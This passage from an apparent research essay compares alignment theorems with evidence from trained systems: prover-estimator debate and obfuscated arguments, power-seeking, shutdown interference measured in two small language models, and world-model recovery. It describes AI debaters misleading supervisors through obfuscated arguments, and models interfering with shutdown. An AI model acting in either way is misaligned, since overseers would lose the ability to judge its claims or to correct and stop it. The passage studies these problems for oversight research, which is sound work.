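Theorists have since used the experimental result to prove a better theorem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one AI breaks a problem into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find a flaw. If one of 1,000 claims is false and neither AI can tell which, the second AI can give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. The first AI can't gain by picking the claim on which that estimate is badly wrong, because it doesn't know which claim that is. The proof also assumes that the argument is stable, so that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion.

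Tests on trained systems can't yet settle whether this works. Irving said in 2026 that models' accuracy decays after a few turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours. He also said he knew of no good solution to obfuscated arguments, a problem he expects to affect any method in which AI systems help supervise stronger ones. Debate theory has therefore been most useful so far as a list of ways the method might fail when models become good enough to try it.

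### What the more useful results had in common

| | Assumption that matters most | What researchers can measure | Evidence from trained systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | Training is about as likely to produce one arrangement of rewards as another | Nothing that would test the theorem | No clear test |
| Shutdown | Choosing lengths at random reflects a real lack of preference | How often a model interferes with shutdown | Interference roughly halved in two small language models |
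| World models | The agent rarely fails across many goals | Failure rate, length of goals, error in the recovered model | Worked in a 20-state environment, even when the assumption was false |
| Debate | Debaters can find a flaw if there is one | How often judges reach the right answer | Models can't yet sustain long debates |

The researchers stated their assumptions openly in all four cases, so openness doesn't separate the successes from the failures. The difference is that anybody can count how often an agent fails at five-step tasks, but nobody knows how to check whether training selects goals in the way Turner and colleagues' argument requires. Openness did help with debate, because people who knew that the guarantee required unlimited computing power knew what to look for when it failed.

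A theorem is also easier to use if it still roughly holds when its assumptions only roughly hold. Richens and colleagues' formula gives the error for any failure rate below 100%, so an engineer could put a measured rate into it. Logical induction's guarantees, by contrast, apply only from some unknown point on. The theorem about translating natural latents also tolerates error, but nobody has reported applying it to a neural network, so this tolerance isn't enough by itself.

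Whether a theorem gets tested on trained systems may depend as much on the researchers as on the mathematics. Richens and colleagues published their theorem and experiment together, and Thornley helped train the first agents to test his own proposal. The power-seeking theorem was published years before someone else looked for related behaviour in a language model. But researchers who intend to run an experiment probably choose assumptions they can test, so the two influences are hard to separate, and four cases are too few to do it. Two of the four are also borderline examples of agent foundations, because the world-model theorem came from Google DeepMind and debate began at OpenAI, and people at such companies have easy access to trained systems.

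An AI prover could try to prove a new theorem suggested by the 20-state experiment, in which the agent has to succeed only on average instead of at every goal. A proof would extend the guarantee to the kind of agent that people train. A prover could also extend the power-seeking theorem to hundreds of new environments, but Ngo's objection would apply to all of them.
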